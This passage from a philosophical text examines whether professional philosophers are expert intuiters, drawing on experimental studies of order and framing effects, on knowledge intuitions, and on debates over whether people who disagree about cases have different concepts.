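Williamson put the burden of proof on the critics, arguing that experimenters who have found a bias only in laypeople can't assume that philosophers share it. Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, put it on the defenders, because the claim that philosophical training protects people from these mistakes is itself empirical. They compared this claim with what psychologists have learned about how people become experts.

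That research gives some reason for doubt. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, note that on well-established accounts of expertise, people need accurate feedback to reach a high level of skill. A chess player who overlooks a threat soon loses a piece, but someone who misjudges the footbridge case never finds out, because there is no agreed way to check the answer. Philosophers do get feedback from teachers and reviewers, but it largely reflects whether other philosophers agree with them. If the profession is wrong about a case, students will learn the mistake from this feedback.

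Philosophers get better feedback about whether their verdicts are consistent than about whether they are true, because a colleague can point out that two verdicts conflict without knowing which is true. *Forming Impressions*, a series of posts about expertise on a philosophy blog, describes much of philosophy as people talking one another into what they consider better intuitions, without anyone having to count as an expert on knowledge or wrongness. If years of such conversations improve anything, they should make people less likely to judge the same case differently when its presentation changes. So experiments on order and wording test philosophers on something they have had a chance to learn.

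Williamson also objects that doubts about intuitions would spread to all judgments. He thinks intuitions are just judgments, or dispositions to judge, of the kind people also make in science and daily life (Cumby 2015, *Concepts, Cases, and Compellingness*). Weinberg answers that scientists have checks that limit their errors and warn them when errors are likely, while philosophers have set out nothing comparable and put no limit on how far-fetched a case may be.

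The dispute over who had the burden of proof mattered more in 2007, when nobody had tested philosophers. Researchers have since tested them directly.

### Order effects among ethicists

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral cases in different orders to philosophers with graduate degrees, other academics and non-academics. One pair was the switch case and the footbridge case. 54 percent of the philosophers rated the two acts as morally equal when the switch case came first, compared with 73 percent when the footbridge case came first. The figures were 55 and 71 percent for other academics, and 53 and 68 percent for non-academics.

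Philosophers with doctorates who worked on ethics, or claimed competence in it, did no better, with figures of 50 and 75 percent. The results were similar for cases about luck, such as a drunk driver who hits either a tree or a girl, and for cases that compare harming someone with failing to help.

Defenders could still say that the philosophers had answered carelessly, or that too few were specialists. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, therefore tried to test philosophers under the conditions where expertise was most likely to help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. The philosophers included 104 professors who specialised in ethics. Each participant judged the switch case and one other, in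 which an agent either pushes a man into the path of a runaway boxcar or drops him there through a trapdoor.

The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond to different versions or descriptions of the case. This group had to wait 15 seconds after reading before they could answer. They took a median of 98 seconds over the first case, compared with 49 seconds for the other half.

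The order of the cases still affected participants' judgments. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated throwing the switch 3.2 on average when they judged it first and 4.2 when they judged it second. These averages include non-philosophers, but the effect was not significantly smaller among philosophers, or among philosophers instructed to reflect. Participants who reflected were more likely to see a moral difference between the two acts, but the order affected them just as much.

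Even the ethics professors' judgments varied with the order of the cases, though they should have been the steadiest group. Only 26 percent of them rated the two acts as equal when the switch came first, compared with 56 percent when it came second. These figures come from just 99 ethicists, so the true effect could be considerably smaller, but they don't support the idea that specialists are immune. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about trolley cases were no steadier than the rest.

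These figures don't rule out every advantage for philosophers. The percentages for ethicists and other philosophers imply that changing the order shifted the share of philosophers who rated the two acts as equal by roughly 14 percentage points, and the share of non-philosophers by roughly 27. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report a trend in this direction, but chance alone would produce one that strong in about one study in twelve. In the 2012 experiment, the difference ran slightly the other way. Philosophers may therefore be somewhat less sensitive to order than other people, but any advantage is modest and doesn't seem to grow with specialisation.

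The instability is harder to explain if philosophers respond to famous cases by recalling what they have read instead of having fresh intuitions, because recalling a settled view should make their answers more stable. This counts against the objection that such recall makes famous cases a poor test.

Horne and Livengood's reply that people in general learn something from the earlier case is also weaker for philosophers, because they are familiar with such cases. Of the philosophers, 77 percent said they already knew about trolley problems and the distinction between killing as a means and killing as a side effect. They presumably knew that philosophers compare the two cases, so they had little left to learn from a short description of one. At most, it reminded them of something they hadn't been thinking about.

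### Lives saved and lives lost

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also gave everyone two problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. One was about a disease expected to kill 800 people, and the other about a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600. Each participant read one problem in terms of people who would be saved and the other in terms of people who would die.

In the first problem they saw, 79 percent of the philosophers chose the gamble when the description mentioned deaths, compared with 32 percent when it mentioned lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 percent. The wording therefore shifted choices by 47 percentage points among philosophers and 40 among the other academics. This result allows for a much smaller undetected advantage among philosophers than the trolley result does. Even at the low end of the margin of error, the wording would shift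 philosophers' choices by about 35 points.

Knowing about framing effects evidently doesn't remove them either. Sixty-two percent of the philosophers said they were familiar with framing effects or with loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equivalent gains. They were no less affected than the others, and neither were the 13 percent who considered themselves experts on the subject. Comparisons between groups of philosophers are less precise, though, because the groups are small.

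Philosophers' choices would be reasonable if they read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", but Schwitzgebel and Cushman give two reasons to doubt that they do. First, experts should know that the experimenter means exactly 200. Second, anyone who reads the words this way should do so whenever they appear, so the wording should matter as much in the second problem as in the first. Instead, participants' second answers were closer to those that people gave to the opposite wording when it came first. Some participants may have noticed that the problems were alike and tried to be consistent, but philosophers did this no more than anyone else.

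### Shooting one prisoner

Tobia and colleagues tested a different kind of wording, using a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. In the story, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot. He offers a foreign visitor the privilege of shooting one of them, and promises to free the other nineteen if the visitor accepts. The visitor was called "Jim" in some copies and "you" in others. Participants said whether the visitor was morally obligated to shoot.

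Of the 40 undergraduates, 53 percent of those who read about Jim said that he was obligated to shoot, but 19 percent of those who read about themselves said that they were. Among the 62 philosophers the pattern was reversed, with 9 percent saying that Jim was obligated and 36 percent saying that they themselves would be. Forty-nine philosophers also judged a trolley case, and 89 percent of those who read about "you" said that it was permissible to throw the switch, compared with 64 percent of those who read about "John". Undergraduates in an earlier study had been more permissive towards John than towards "you".

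Tobia and colleagues concluded that the bias had reversed with training rather than disappeared. They allow that the wording might reflect a relevant difference, for instance if philosophers think their own motives are better than Jim's. But anyone defending the intuitions this way would need evidence that philosophers believe this and that it is true.

The samples were small, though. If the two versions of the Jim story went to equal numbers of philosophers, the difference was between about 11 people and 3. Later evidence suggests this difference was a fluke. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested a similar change of wording in a much more powerful experiment and found no significant effect on either ethicists or laypeople. They also mention another failed replication. Tobia's result is therefore weak evidence against the expertise defence.

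### Five biases

Horvath and Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople on five biases. The ethicists had at least a master's degree in philosophy and either specialised in ethics or claimed competence in it. Participants read five moral cases, each worded to either encourage or discourage agreement with a moral claim.

In one case, a shark is swimming towards five people. Carl can draw it away by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman in its path. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others rated the same claim with an ending about the fisherman being killed instead.

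Across the five cases combined, the wording significantly affected both groups' judgments. The effect was larger among laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann say that the two groups' judgments were fairly close, without the stark differences one would expect between experts and beginners in chess or mathematics.

| What changed | Laypeople | Ethicists |
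|---|---|---|
| Lives saved or lost in a gamble like the disease problem | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| "Saved" or "killed" in the shark case | Clear effect | No clear effect |
| How people mentally group costs and benefits | Weak evidence of an effect | Weak evidence of an effect |
| An irrelevant extra option | Weak evidence of an effect | Weak evidence of an effect |
| "You" or another person as the agent | No clear effect | No clear effect |

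In the table, "weak evidence" means that a result was significant only on a less demanding test, which looked for an effect in the predicted direction alone.

The shark case is the best evidence here for skill at reading cases, since the wording clearly affected laypeople but not ethicists. But a clear effect in one group and none in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. When another researcher asked, Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledged that the result for this case would not stay significant if they corrected for having tested several biases, but they would still bet that it holds up.

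When they described the study online, a reader suggested that the word "killed" might make people imagine that Carl wants the fisherman dead, which it would be sensible to care about. They replied that nothing in the story supports this, so anyone who imagines it has misread the case, and ethicists would still have the advantage of reading it correctly. This seems right, and it suggests that skill at reading cases might be mostly a matter of not adding things to the story.

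Even if the advantage is real, it is of limited use to a philosopher who wants to rely on her own verdict because, as Horvath and Wiegmann point out, she can't tell from the armchair which biases she has escaped. She would have to look up the experiments, and even then she could claim only that ethicists resist a particular influence in particular circumstances, whereas the expertise defence promised general protection. Philosophers may be better than others at ignoring some distractions when they read cases, but not the best-known one.

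### Theories that follow the cases

In their 2012 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman seemed to find that philosophers' verdicts on cases shaped their theories. If philosophers had better theories to guide them, one would expect the theories to keep their verdicts stable instead. Among philosophers who read the switch case before the footbridge case, 62 percent said that killing one person as a means to saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect, compared with 46 percent of those who read the footbridge case first. Apparently the order influenced how some of them judged the cases, and they then accepted a principle to match.

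This would be a serious problem for philosophers who appeal to their theories, but the result didn't hold up well. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 percent, a small difference in the opposite direction. The 2015 experiment differed in several ways, and too few participants were in conditions like the original ones for a proper comparison. A different influence did appear: 32 percent of philosophers who had judged the trapdoor case said that harming someone face to face is better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22 percent of those who had judged the push. Most of the philosophers knew the relevant distinction, but it didn't keep their verdict on the switch case steady. It would still be rash to conclude that philosophers generally invent principles to fit whatever case they have just read.

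Free will offers another test, because the experts have theories about the question at issue. Some philosophers, called compatibilists, think that people can act freely even if earlier events determine everything they do. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that extraversion still helped to predict the judgments of specialists in this debate. Unlike a change of wording, personality might influence which theories a philosopher finds attractive and goes on to study. Theories acquired in this way would preserve the bias instead of correcting it.

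### Philosophers on knowledge

Philosophers have had more success with intuitions about knowledge. In a 2016 study, Horvath and Wiegmann tested specialists in the theory of knowledge and laypeople. In one case, only 3.8 percent of the specialists agreed that a little girl knew the outcome of a coin flip, compared with 33.8 percent of the laypeople. The researchers suspected that something about the test had produced the surprising lay result, so they gave six versions of the case to 178 new laypeople, each of whom read only one. Overall, 36 percent still said the girl knew.

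The specialists seem to be right, since someone who correctly predicts a coin flip doesn't normally know how it will land. The result supports the idea that specialists understand the concept of knowledge better. Another possible explanation is that some laypeople used "knew" loosely, to mean that the girl felt sure. A specialist who avoids this has read the question more carefully, but may not understand the concept better.

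The same study also cast doubt on a supposed consensus among philosophers. In a famous case, a man drives through an area full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. Textbooks report broad agreement that he doesn't know it is a barn. Horvath and Wiegmann wrote new cases on this pattern, including one with counterfeit banknotes, and most specialists tended to say that the person does know. Laypeople tended to agree, as they did about Darrel, who correctly identifies an animal among many lookalikes.

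So either the specialists' intuitions were wrong or the textbooks misreport them. Both possibilities are a problem for anyone who trusts the profession's agreed verdicts because experts endorse them. But the result also counts against the suspicion that philosophers merely repeat what their teachers told them. Those who had just learned the textbook answer should have denied knowledge in the new cases, unless they failed to notice how closely these resembled the barn case.

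In 2020, Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman compared philosophers with academics in other subjects in two studies, which had 1,174 and 947 participants according to Stich and Machery. They found that philosophers attribute knowledge differently from all other academics, and asked in their title whether this makes philosophers "expert or esoteric".

A defender will say that philosophers are experts. They are the only academics who study what knowledge is, and nobody would worry if chemists judged chemical questions differently from historians. On this view, philosophers have noticed important distinctions that everyone else overlooks.

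But training could produce the same difference without giving philosophers any insight. Students learn what their teachers say about standard cases, and those who give unusual answers may get lower marks or lose interest and leave. After a few generations, philosophers would agree with one another and disagree with everyone else, whether or not their answers were true. Law students similarly learn to use "consideration" for whatever each side gives in exchange under a contract. They aren't wrong, but their usage isn't evidence of what other people mean by the word.

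Researchers could test these explanations by following students from before their first philosophy class and recording who changes their mind, who leaves, and what precedes the change. If students came to share the philosophers' answer after a distinction was explained to them, without hearing which answer philosophers give, that would suggest insight, whereas changing only after learning the accepted answer would suggest conformity. Researchers could also test whether the distinction convinces historians and biologists, whose careers don't depend on philosophy.

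For now, the evidence that philosophers have better concepts is stronger than the evidence that they have better theories or are generally better at ignoring wording. But it comes from judgments about knowledge. Nobody has found a comparable moral case, in which ethicists give an obviously correct answer and a third of laypeople get it wrong. Such a finding would be hard to interpret because, as Tobia and colleagues point out, there is no generally accepted way to check whether moral claims are true, and most methods philosophers favor rely on moral intuitions.

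### If not philosophers, who?

These results matter for Bealer's approximation claim. Its defenders could respond to surveys of the public by saying that the participants were skimming or distracted, but this is much harder to say about philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite studies in which philosophers did unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test and philosophy graduate students were much better than other groups at weighing arguments. The philosophers in the reflection group were also explicitly told to consider other descriptions of the case. If these philosophers were in poor conditions for judging a case that takes a minute to read, it is hard to see who could be in good ones.

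Philosophers' answers to the disease problem were no better than other people's. The wording determined the choice of at least 47 percent of philosophers, so if one of the two programmes really is better, framing alone made nearly a quarter of their answers wrong. As with Tversky and Kahneman's participants, this doesn't follow if the programmes are equally good. But even then, a philosopher who sees the problem clearly should have no reason to prefer different programmes in the two versions, and the wording evidently changed many philosophers' preferences.

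Bealer can reply that neither the disease problem nor the switch case is elementary. The experiments are consistent with this reply, since they tested no case as simple as the unpaid loan, and nothing suggests that rewording that case would lead ethicists to approve of keeping the fifty dollars. But philosophers have treated the switch case as a starting point for moral theory for decades. If even specialists can't judge it steadily, Bealer can keep the approximation claim only by applying it to fewer of the cases on which philosophers rely.

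He could also say that hard cases require long discussion, perhaps over generations, and that a single questionnaire can't show where that discussion would lead. Schwitzgebel and Cushman are partly sympathetic to this. They wouldn't expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote one of the classic papers on trolley cases, to change her mind about whether the push and the switch are equivalent because of the order in which she read them. They are probably right, but someone who has defended a view in print for years can give steady answers because she remembers her conclusion. Her steadiness would be evidence about what careful argument can achieve, but it wouldn't show that the case strikes her, before any argument, as it would strike an ideal thinker.

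The difference between philosophers and other academics over knowledge raises a separate difficulty. Historians and biologists are presumably about as intelligent and attentive as philosophers, so poor cognitive conditions can't easily explain the difference. If both groups are answering the same question, one of them is making mistakes that good conditions don't prevent. On Bealer's theory, the likely explanation is that this group doesn't fully understand the concept of knowledge. If the other academics are the ones mistaken, then even highly educated people commonly lack determinate possession of a very ordinary concept, and the approximation claim covers few people. If the philosophers are mistaken, their training has weakened their grasp of a concept they study. A defender can reply that philosophers have acquired a different concept from everyone else, but then philosophers who test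 theories against their own intuitions are no longer investigating what other people call knowledge.

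## The reply that people who disagree have different concepts

If philosophers and historians have different concepts of knowledge, they can give opposite answers about the same story without either group being wrong. Defenders of intuitions can give this reply, called concept divergence, to almost any survey. In doing so, they reject the fourth step of the case against intuitions, that the people who gave conflicting verdicts all determinately possessed the same concept. But that step is also false if people share a concept that some of them understand badly, and in that case some of their verdicts are mistaken. Defenders who reject the step therefore have to say whether people have different concepts or some people misunderstand a shared one.

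### Why two people might answer differently

The philosopher Ernest Sosa replied to the 2001 survey at Rutgers by proposing that people who disagree may have different concepts. *Virtue, Intuition, and Philosophical Methodology* (Ichikawa 2011) quotes his suggestion that East Asians might use "knowledge" for a status that depends partly on a person's community, while Westerners use it for one that hardly does. Someone who says that a man knows and someone who says that he doesn't could then both be right. If the communal standard is stricter, it might explain why East Asian students were less willing than Western students to say that the man with the rewired brain knows the temperature, but it wouldn't explain why they were more willing to say that Bob knows in the car case.

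Frank Jackson went further in 1998, holding that if two people judge a Gettier case differently, and neither is confused about the story, they have different concepts of knowledge. He later became more flexible. In *On Gettier holdouts*, he argues that there is no single right response to evidence that many people count Gettier cases as knowledge. In *Philosophical theory and intuitional evidence*, Goldman (2002) reaches a similar position. He argues that a person's intuitions could be reliable evidence of the content of her own concept, by which he means a structure in her mind. Her verdicts would naturally be a good guide to that structure, and nobody else's concept has to match it.

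On Bealer's theory, two people can also disagree because one of them imperfectly grasps a concept they share. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. It seemed to Putnam that this liquid isn't water. Bealer supposes it would have seemed to the philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap that it is. Bealer thinks Carnap's theories temporarily disrupted an otherwise full understanding of the everyday concept of water. He doesn't think either man misunderstood the concept in the way Burge's patient misunderstands arthritis.

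One of Bealer's students had a lapse of this kind when he thought that −3 was a prime number. He was also sure that a prime is divisible only by one and itself. He saw that −3 equals 3 times −1, so it has other divisors and can't be prime. Then he noticed that 3 equals −3 times −1, so 3 wouldn't be prime either if negative numbers counted. He concluded that the definition must cover only natural numbers. Bealer thinks this reasoning shows that the student understood the concept all along.

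Finally, two people may share a concept and fully understand it, but disagree because one of them was tired or skimmed the story. As with partial understanding, one of their verdicts is then false and the defender can only excuse the mistake, whereas both verdicts could be true if the two people had different concepts.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose Ana says that Paul knows his wife is in hospital, and Ben says that he doesn't.

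If Ana and Ben have different concepts, Ana should also call other lucky true beliefs of this sort knowledge, and more time or more examples shouldn't change her mind. Once they have each explained what they mean by "knows", they should find that they have nothing left to argue about. Ichikawa reports that Sosa's model for this is a story by William James, in which some campers argued about whether a man who walks round a tree also goes round a squirrel that keeps to the far side of the trunk. James told them that he does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing its front, side and back. He thought they had no reason to go on arguing after that.

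If Ana only partly understands the concept that Ben has mastered, she should be able to correct herself as Bealer's student did, by comparing cases, without learning new facts about the world. Among many people like Ana and Ben, most changes of mind should be from Ana's view to Ben's.

If Ana was simply inattentive, she should change her answer when she rereads the story in a quiet room. She will probably also get some facts wrong when someone asks her about the story.

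Suppose a Northlander thinks the bystander should push the man off the footbridge, and a Southlander thinks that would be wrong. If they have different concepts of wrongness, they too should be able to resolve their disagreement by explaining their terms. If one of them only partly understands the concept, thinking about the loop and the trapdoor should move people in one country towards the other country's verdict. If they disagree because of inattention, the gap between the countries should shrink when people take more care. We can't use the Moral Machine survey to decide between these explanations, because visitors judged each case once and nobody asked them what they meant by "should".

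The prediction that the two would part as friends looks wrong. Suppose they are standing on the bridge together, and the Northlander has explained exactly what he means by "wrong" but is still about to push the man.

### Could anything count against the reply?

Stich pointed out that if different verdicts are enough to prove that people have different concepts, no survey could show that their intuitions conflict. He challenged Sosa to say what makes two concepts different.

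Ichikawa reports, and largely accepts, Sosa's answer that James settled the argument about the squirrel without any theory of concepts. James described two things the campers might mean and let them see that the man does one and not the other. This is a good answer, but it implies that a defender who attributes a disagreement to different concepts should describe both concepts and have some evidence that people use them, apart from the verdicts she is trying to explain. Sosa described a communal kind of knowledge, and the Rutgers survey offers faint evidence of one. It included versions of the story about the rewired brain in which community elders had approved the change or the whole community shared it. The East Asian and Western students differed significantly only in the version where the change affected one man alone. That fits Sosa's idea, but it does not explain the car case, in which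 the community plays no part.

Such a sign is harder to find for partial understanding. Bealer (1998), in *Concept Possession*, considers a person who has no intuitions about some question and would still have none however intelligent she became. He says we should conclude that she doesn't determinately possess the concept, because nothing else could explain why she has no intuitions. He also stresses that his definition describes a general way of understanding things, and that critics are wrong to apply its conditions to a particular person's grasp of a particular concept. This is reasonable in a definition, but it leaves researchers with no practical way to find out whether a survey participant understands "knows".

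Bealer says that Carnap would have come round to Putnam's view if he had thought for long enough about further cases, such as a planet where the stones that look like diamonds are really cubic zirconia. Perhaps he would have. But an admirer of Carnap could just as easily say that the lapse was Putnam's, and that Putnam would have corrected it in time. Nothing apart from the verdict about Twin Earth settles which of them had the lapse.

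The student is a much better case for Bealer, because the signs of a lapse don't depend on anyone else's opinion about −3. He noticed that his own judgments conflicted and resolved the conflict himself. Researchers could look for the same thing in a survey. Suppose someone says that Paul knows, but also that nobody can know a thing by luck. Those answers are hard to reconcile. Researchers could show her both, without saying what philosophers think, and see which she gives up. If nearly everyone gave up the verdict on Paul, that would be evidence of a lapse. If half gave up the principle about luck instead, it would be hard to tell which half had understood.

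### A dispute about words

Weinberg and Crowley (2009), in *Loose Constitutivity and Armchair Philosophy*, compare the idea that people's intuitions determine what their concepts apply to with drawing the target after the dart has landed. Nobody misses, but each thrower has a different target. So although this reply was meant to defend philosophy against surveys, a philosopher who wants to know what knowledge is will need surveys to find out who has which intuitions, because she can't do that from her armchair.

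It also changes what philosophers can claim to have learned. Schwarz's *Discoveries merely about concepts* describes how Jackson and Williamson disagree about what Gettier discovered. Jackson thinks Gettier showed that our concept of knowledge differs from our concept of justified true belief. Williamson thinks he showed something about knowledge itself, and that a discovery merely about our concepts would mainly interest people who study concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, philosophers often don't say whether they are studying the concept or knowledge itself. They can leave the question open as long as everyone has the same concept. But if Ana and Ben have different ones, Ana learns nothing about what she calls knowledge from a theory built on Ben's intuitions.

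Sosa accepts the consequence and thinks it harmless. If two cultures use "knowledge" for two different things, people can value both, just as a driver can care about both speed and fuel economy. Ichikawa agrees, and they may be right about knowledge. Stich objects that people sometimes have to choose between two things they value. That objection is much stronger for morality, because the bystander can't both push the man and leave him alone. Telling him that the push is wrong in one sense but not in another doesn't help him decide.

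Ichikawa has a different objection to Sosa. If East Asian students in New Jersey meant something else by "know", then a teacher who overheard one of them ask "Do you know what time it is?" couldn't correctly report that she had asked whether her classmate knew the time, which is very hard to believe. Sosa could answer that the two meanings coincide in everyday talk and differ only in unusual cases. But Burge's patient also talks about arthritis much as his doctor does, apart from the odd claim about his thigh, and we say that he is wrong about arthritis, not that he means something else by the word. If we treat the students the same way, we should say that they share our concept and that some people's verdicts are false.

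The philosopher Brian Weatherson offers a compromise in which a word refers to whichever fairly natural category best fits people's intuitions overall. A category is natural in this sense if it marks a real similarity between things, as "electron" does and "electron or teapot" doesn't. Ana and Ben could then disagree about Paul and still both be talking about knowledge, because the same category best fits what each of them says overall. Weinberg and Crowley point out that this view makes it unlikely that people are wrong about everything, but doesn't guarantee that any particular verdict is true. It doesn't even guarantee one shared concept, since there might be several equally natural categories nearby, or none. A philosopher who wants to use the traveller and the poodles against a theory needs the verdict about that case to be true. Weatherson developed the view to weaken such counterexamples.

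### One person, two answers

The reply that people have different concepts is most plausible when two groups differ consistently across many cases. It is much less plausible for framing effects. To apply it to the experiment about Karl, a defender would have to say that reading the cases in a different order gave people a different concept within a few minutes.

She might say something similar. A man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player, and nobody thinks either judgment is mistaken. Perhaps the standard for "wrong" also shifts with the conversation, and the footbridge case raises it. But someone who makes both judgments about the man's height feels no need to take either back, whereas people in *Fallible but improvable* often revised their inconsistent moral answers. This suggests that they thought the answers conflicted.

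Temporary lapses fit these results better. If Carnap's theories could disturb his grasp of the concept of water, perhaps an earlier story can briefly disturb someone's grasp of wrongness. Reflection should then restore it. But in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, philosophers told to reflect were as sensitive to order as the rest. A minute and a half isn't long to reflect, though, and García-Arnaldos (2026) draws on Sosa to argue that philosophers refine and evaluate their intuitions as they work, so testing them only once can mislead.

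Bealer would probably agree. He says that lapses are everywhere in philosophy, especially in ethics, and that they can be deeply hidden and take long, hard work to recover from. This lets him explain almost any conflict between moral intuitions without giving up his theory of concepts. But if hidden lapses are that common in ethics, then people often don't come close to good conditions when they judge moral cases. That weakens the approximation claim in the same area where the surveys cast doubt on it.

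### Ambiguous questions and extra verbs

Researchers have sometimes found the independent evidence that the reply needs. In 2011, Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood argued that the question about Gödel is ambiguous. John thinks he is using the name to talk about the man who proved the theorem. The reader knows about the theft, and from her point of view he may be talking about the thief. When Sytsma and Livengood reworded the question to specify whose point of view they meant, their Western participants' answers changed. So some people who seemed to disagree with Kripke had probably answered a different question.

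This ambiguity isn't enough to explain the difference between cultures. In 2015, Sytsma, Livengood and two colleagues controlled for it and still found a difference between Western and Japanese participants. Their two studies are a good model for testing the reply. The first described two readings of the question and showed that the choice between them matters, and the second tested whether that choice explained the whole difference. But the ambiguity is in the question, not in anyone's concept of reference, so even if it had explained the whole difference, that would have supported a weaker claim than Sosa's.

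Languages with more than one verb for "know" come closer to what Sosa had in mind. English speakers would normally translate both of the Japanese verbs *shitte-iru* and *wakatte-iru* as "know", but Masaharu Mizumoto has found that Japanese speakers can give quite different answers about the same story depending on which verb the question contains. If English speakers sometimes use "know" roughly like one verb and sometimes like the other, two of them could seem to disagree about a case when they don't. The Japanese verbs would be the independent sign of this difference in meaning, since they exist regardless of how anyone answers the question about Paul.

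But this evidence doesn't divide people into groups with rival concepts. The same Japanese speakers understand both verbs, and English speakers can presumably grasp the distinction once someone explains it. Nor does the evidence give any reason to think that a concept peculiar to one culture explains disagreements within an English-speaking classroom. For now, like the Bengali answers about Paul, it is mainly a reason to be careful with translated questions. Nobody seems to have found a language with one word for the Northlanders' "wrong" and another for the Southlanders'.

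### Moral Twin Earth

When people on Putnam's Twin Earth say "water", they are talking about the liquid in their own lakes. If a visitor from Earth tells them that water is H2O and they deny it, the two sides don't actually disagree, because they are using "water" for different liquids. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons asked whether the same would be true of "wrong".

They imagined a Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants differ from us a little, feeling guilt more readily and sympathy less. Suppose that our use of "right" and "wrong" ultimately follows the consequences of actions, while theirs follows a set of strict rules. Both populations use the words to decide what to do and to praise and blame one another. Now a traveller from Earth says that it is right to break a promise to prevent a greater harm, and a Twin Earthling says that it is wrong. Horgan and Timmons thought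 it clear that these two disagree. Unlike the people arguing about water, the two don't seem to be talking past each other.

Horgan and Timmons were attacking the theory that a moral word refers to whatever property regulates people's use of it. But their example also counts against explaining moral splits by saying that the two sides have different concepts. Northlanders and Southlanders differ far less than the inhabitants of the two planets do. If people on different planets can disagree about what is wrong, it would be odd to say that people in two countries can't.

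The argument relies on an intuition about a far-fetched case, so a sceptic about intuitions can hardly use it consistently. Janice Dowell objected in 2016 that knowing our own language gives us no special insight into what words would mean in an imaginary one. A defender of intuitions can make the same objection, but she would then be dismissing an intuition that many philosophers share in order to protect intuitions that people disagree about.

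David Plunkett and Tim Sundell answered in 2013 that people can disagree even though they mean different things by a word, because they may be arguing about how to use it. Two politicians who dispute whether addiction is a "disease" may agree on all the medical facts but still argue about the word, because hospitals and courts treat people differently once it applies to them. Northlanders and Southlanders might similarly be arguing about which concept should guide what people do, which would explain why they go on arguing after defining their terms. But this doesn't help someone who wants to rely on her intuitions, because even if they show what her own concept covers, the argument is about which concept people should use.

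Suppose the two planets do share a concept. Since their verdicts differ so much, they seem to share it because they both use it to guide choices and to praise and blame. Bealer needs more than this, because someone who fully possesses the concept of wrongness just by using it in these ways can still be mistaken about many actions. If she must also give the right verdicts to possess it, her understanding guarantees that she is mostly right, but then people who disagree a great deal can't all possess the concept. So it is hard to see how the defender can fully secure both real disagreement and a guarantee of truth.

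### Verdicts that come with the concept

One way to ease this problem is to say that the concept requires only a few verdicts. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau argued in 2014 that some substantial moral claims are true simply because of what the moral concepts are, much as it is true that bachelors are unmarried. They call these claims moral fixed points. Their examples include the claims that there is something wrong with slaughtering people for recreation, and with breaking a promise just because keeping it would be inconvenient, when somebody is relying on it. On their view, a code of behaviour that rejected all the fixed points wouldn't be a *moral* code.

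This reply fits the case of the man who keeps the fifty dollars very well. Someone who sees nothing at all wrong with what he does may not be thinking about wrongness, and we would have some evidence for this beyond that one verdict if they were equally untroubled by other broken promises. The reply would also explain why framing experiments don't get people to approve of torturing children.

The fixed points don't help with the footbridge case. They imply only that a feature counts against an action, not that the action is wrong all things considered. A Northlander can agree that there is something wrong with killing a man and still think that saving five people matters more. So the claims that come with the concept are ones that almost nobody disputes, and philosophers have to settle the disputed cases some other way.

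Bart Streumer and Daan Evers objected in 2016 that the view makes certain philosophers look less competent than they are. Error theorists hold that nothing is right or wrong, because the moral facts that moral claims require don't exist. They therefore deny that recreational slaughter is wrong, though they have no wish to take part in it. If the claim "recreational slaughter is wrong" is true simply because of the concepts involved, error theorists seem to have a poor grasp of those concepts. But they have often spent decades studying moral language, and they make no identifiable mistakes in using it.

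A defender can retreat to the conditional claim that *if* anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is. An error theorist can accept that, just as someone who doesn't believe in witches can accept that any witch would have magical powers. For most people this is enough, because they already think that some things are wrong. But understanding the concept of wrongness no longer shows that anything is wrong, so an intuition that the man with the fifty dollars acts wrongly needs some other support.

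### When understanding isn't enough

Alexander Sarch argues that Bealer's theory of concepts faces serious problems, and that even if it were true, it wouldn't show that philosophers can answer their central questions by reflecting on their intuitions. I could define a perfect translation without showing that anyone could produce one of a given poem. Similarly, a correct account of what it takes to possess a concept determinately doesn't show that anyone can possess the concept of goodness in that way. Bealer's example of the diarist makes it plausible that someone could fully understand "multigon", but Bealer left open whether anyone could fully understand moral concepts.

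Some philosophers think this debate starts from a mistake. In *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, Cappelen denies that philosophers characteristically rely on intuitions as evidence, and complains that nobody had made a careful case that they do. In his view, philosophers give arguments and draw on things people already know but haven't put into words. For example, Kripke points out that a man who knows only that Feynman is "a physicist or something" can still use the name to refer to Feynman. Readers can tell this is true from a lifetime's experience of names, not because it strikes them as true. Cappelen concludes that experimental philosophy rests on a false assumption. *Concept revision, concept application and the role of intuitions in Gettier cases* defends a middle position: intuitions about what a concept requires serve as evidence in arguments from Gettier cases, but intuitions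 about which cases the concept covers don't. Cappelen may well be right about how philosophers argue. But if half of readers say that the man in the footbridge case should be pushed and half say that he shouldn't, many of them lack the knowledge they think they have, whether or not we call their verdicts intuitions.

Edouard Machery, in his 2017 book *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, thinks that people judge well in ordinary life but less reliably about the cases philosophers choose. These cases tend to be unusual and to separate things that normally go together. A justified true belief is hardly ever true by luck, and pushing someone to his death hardly ever saves five lives. A person's skill with a concept may depend on those normal connections, much as a bathroom scale that works well for people is useless for weighing a letter. People can therefore misjudge a case they fully understand,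 because the case itself makes good judgment difficult.

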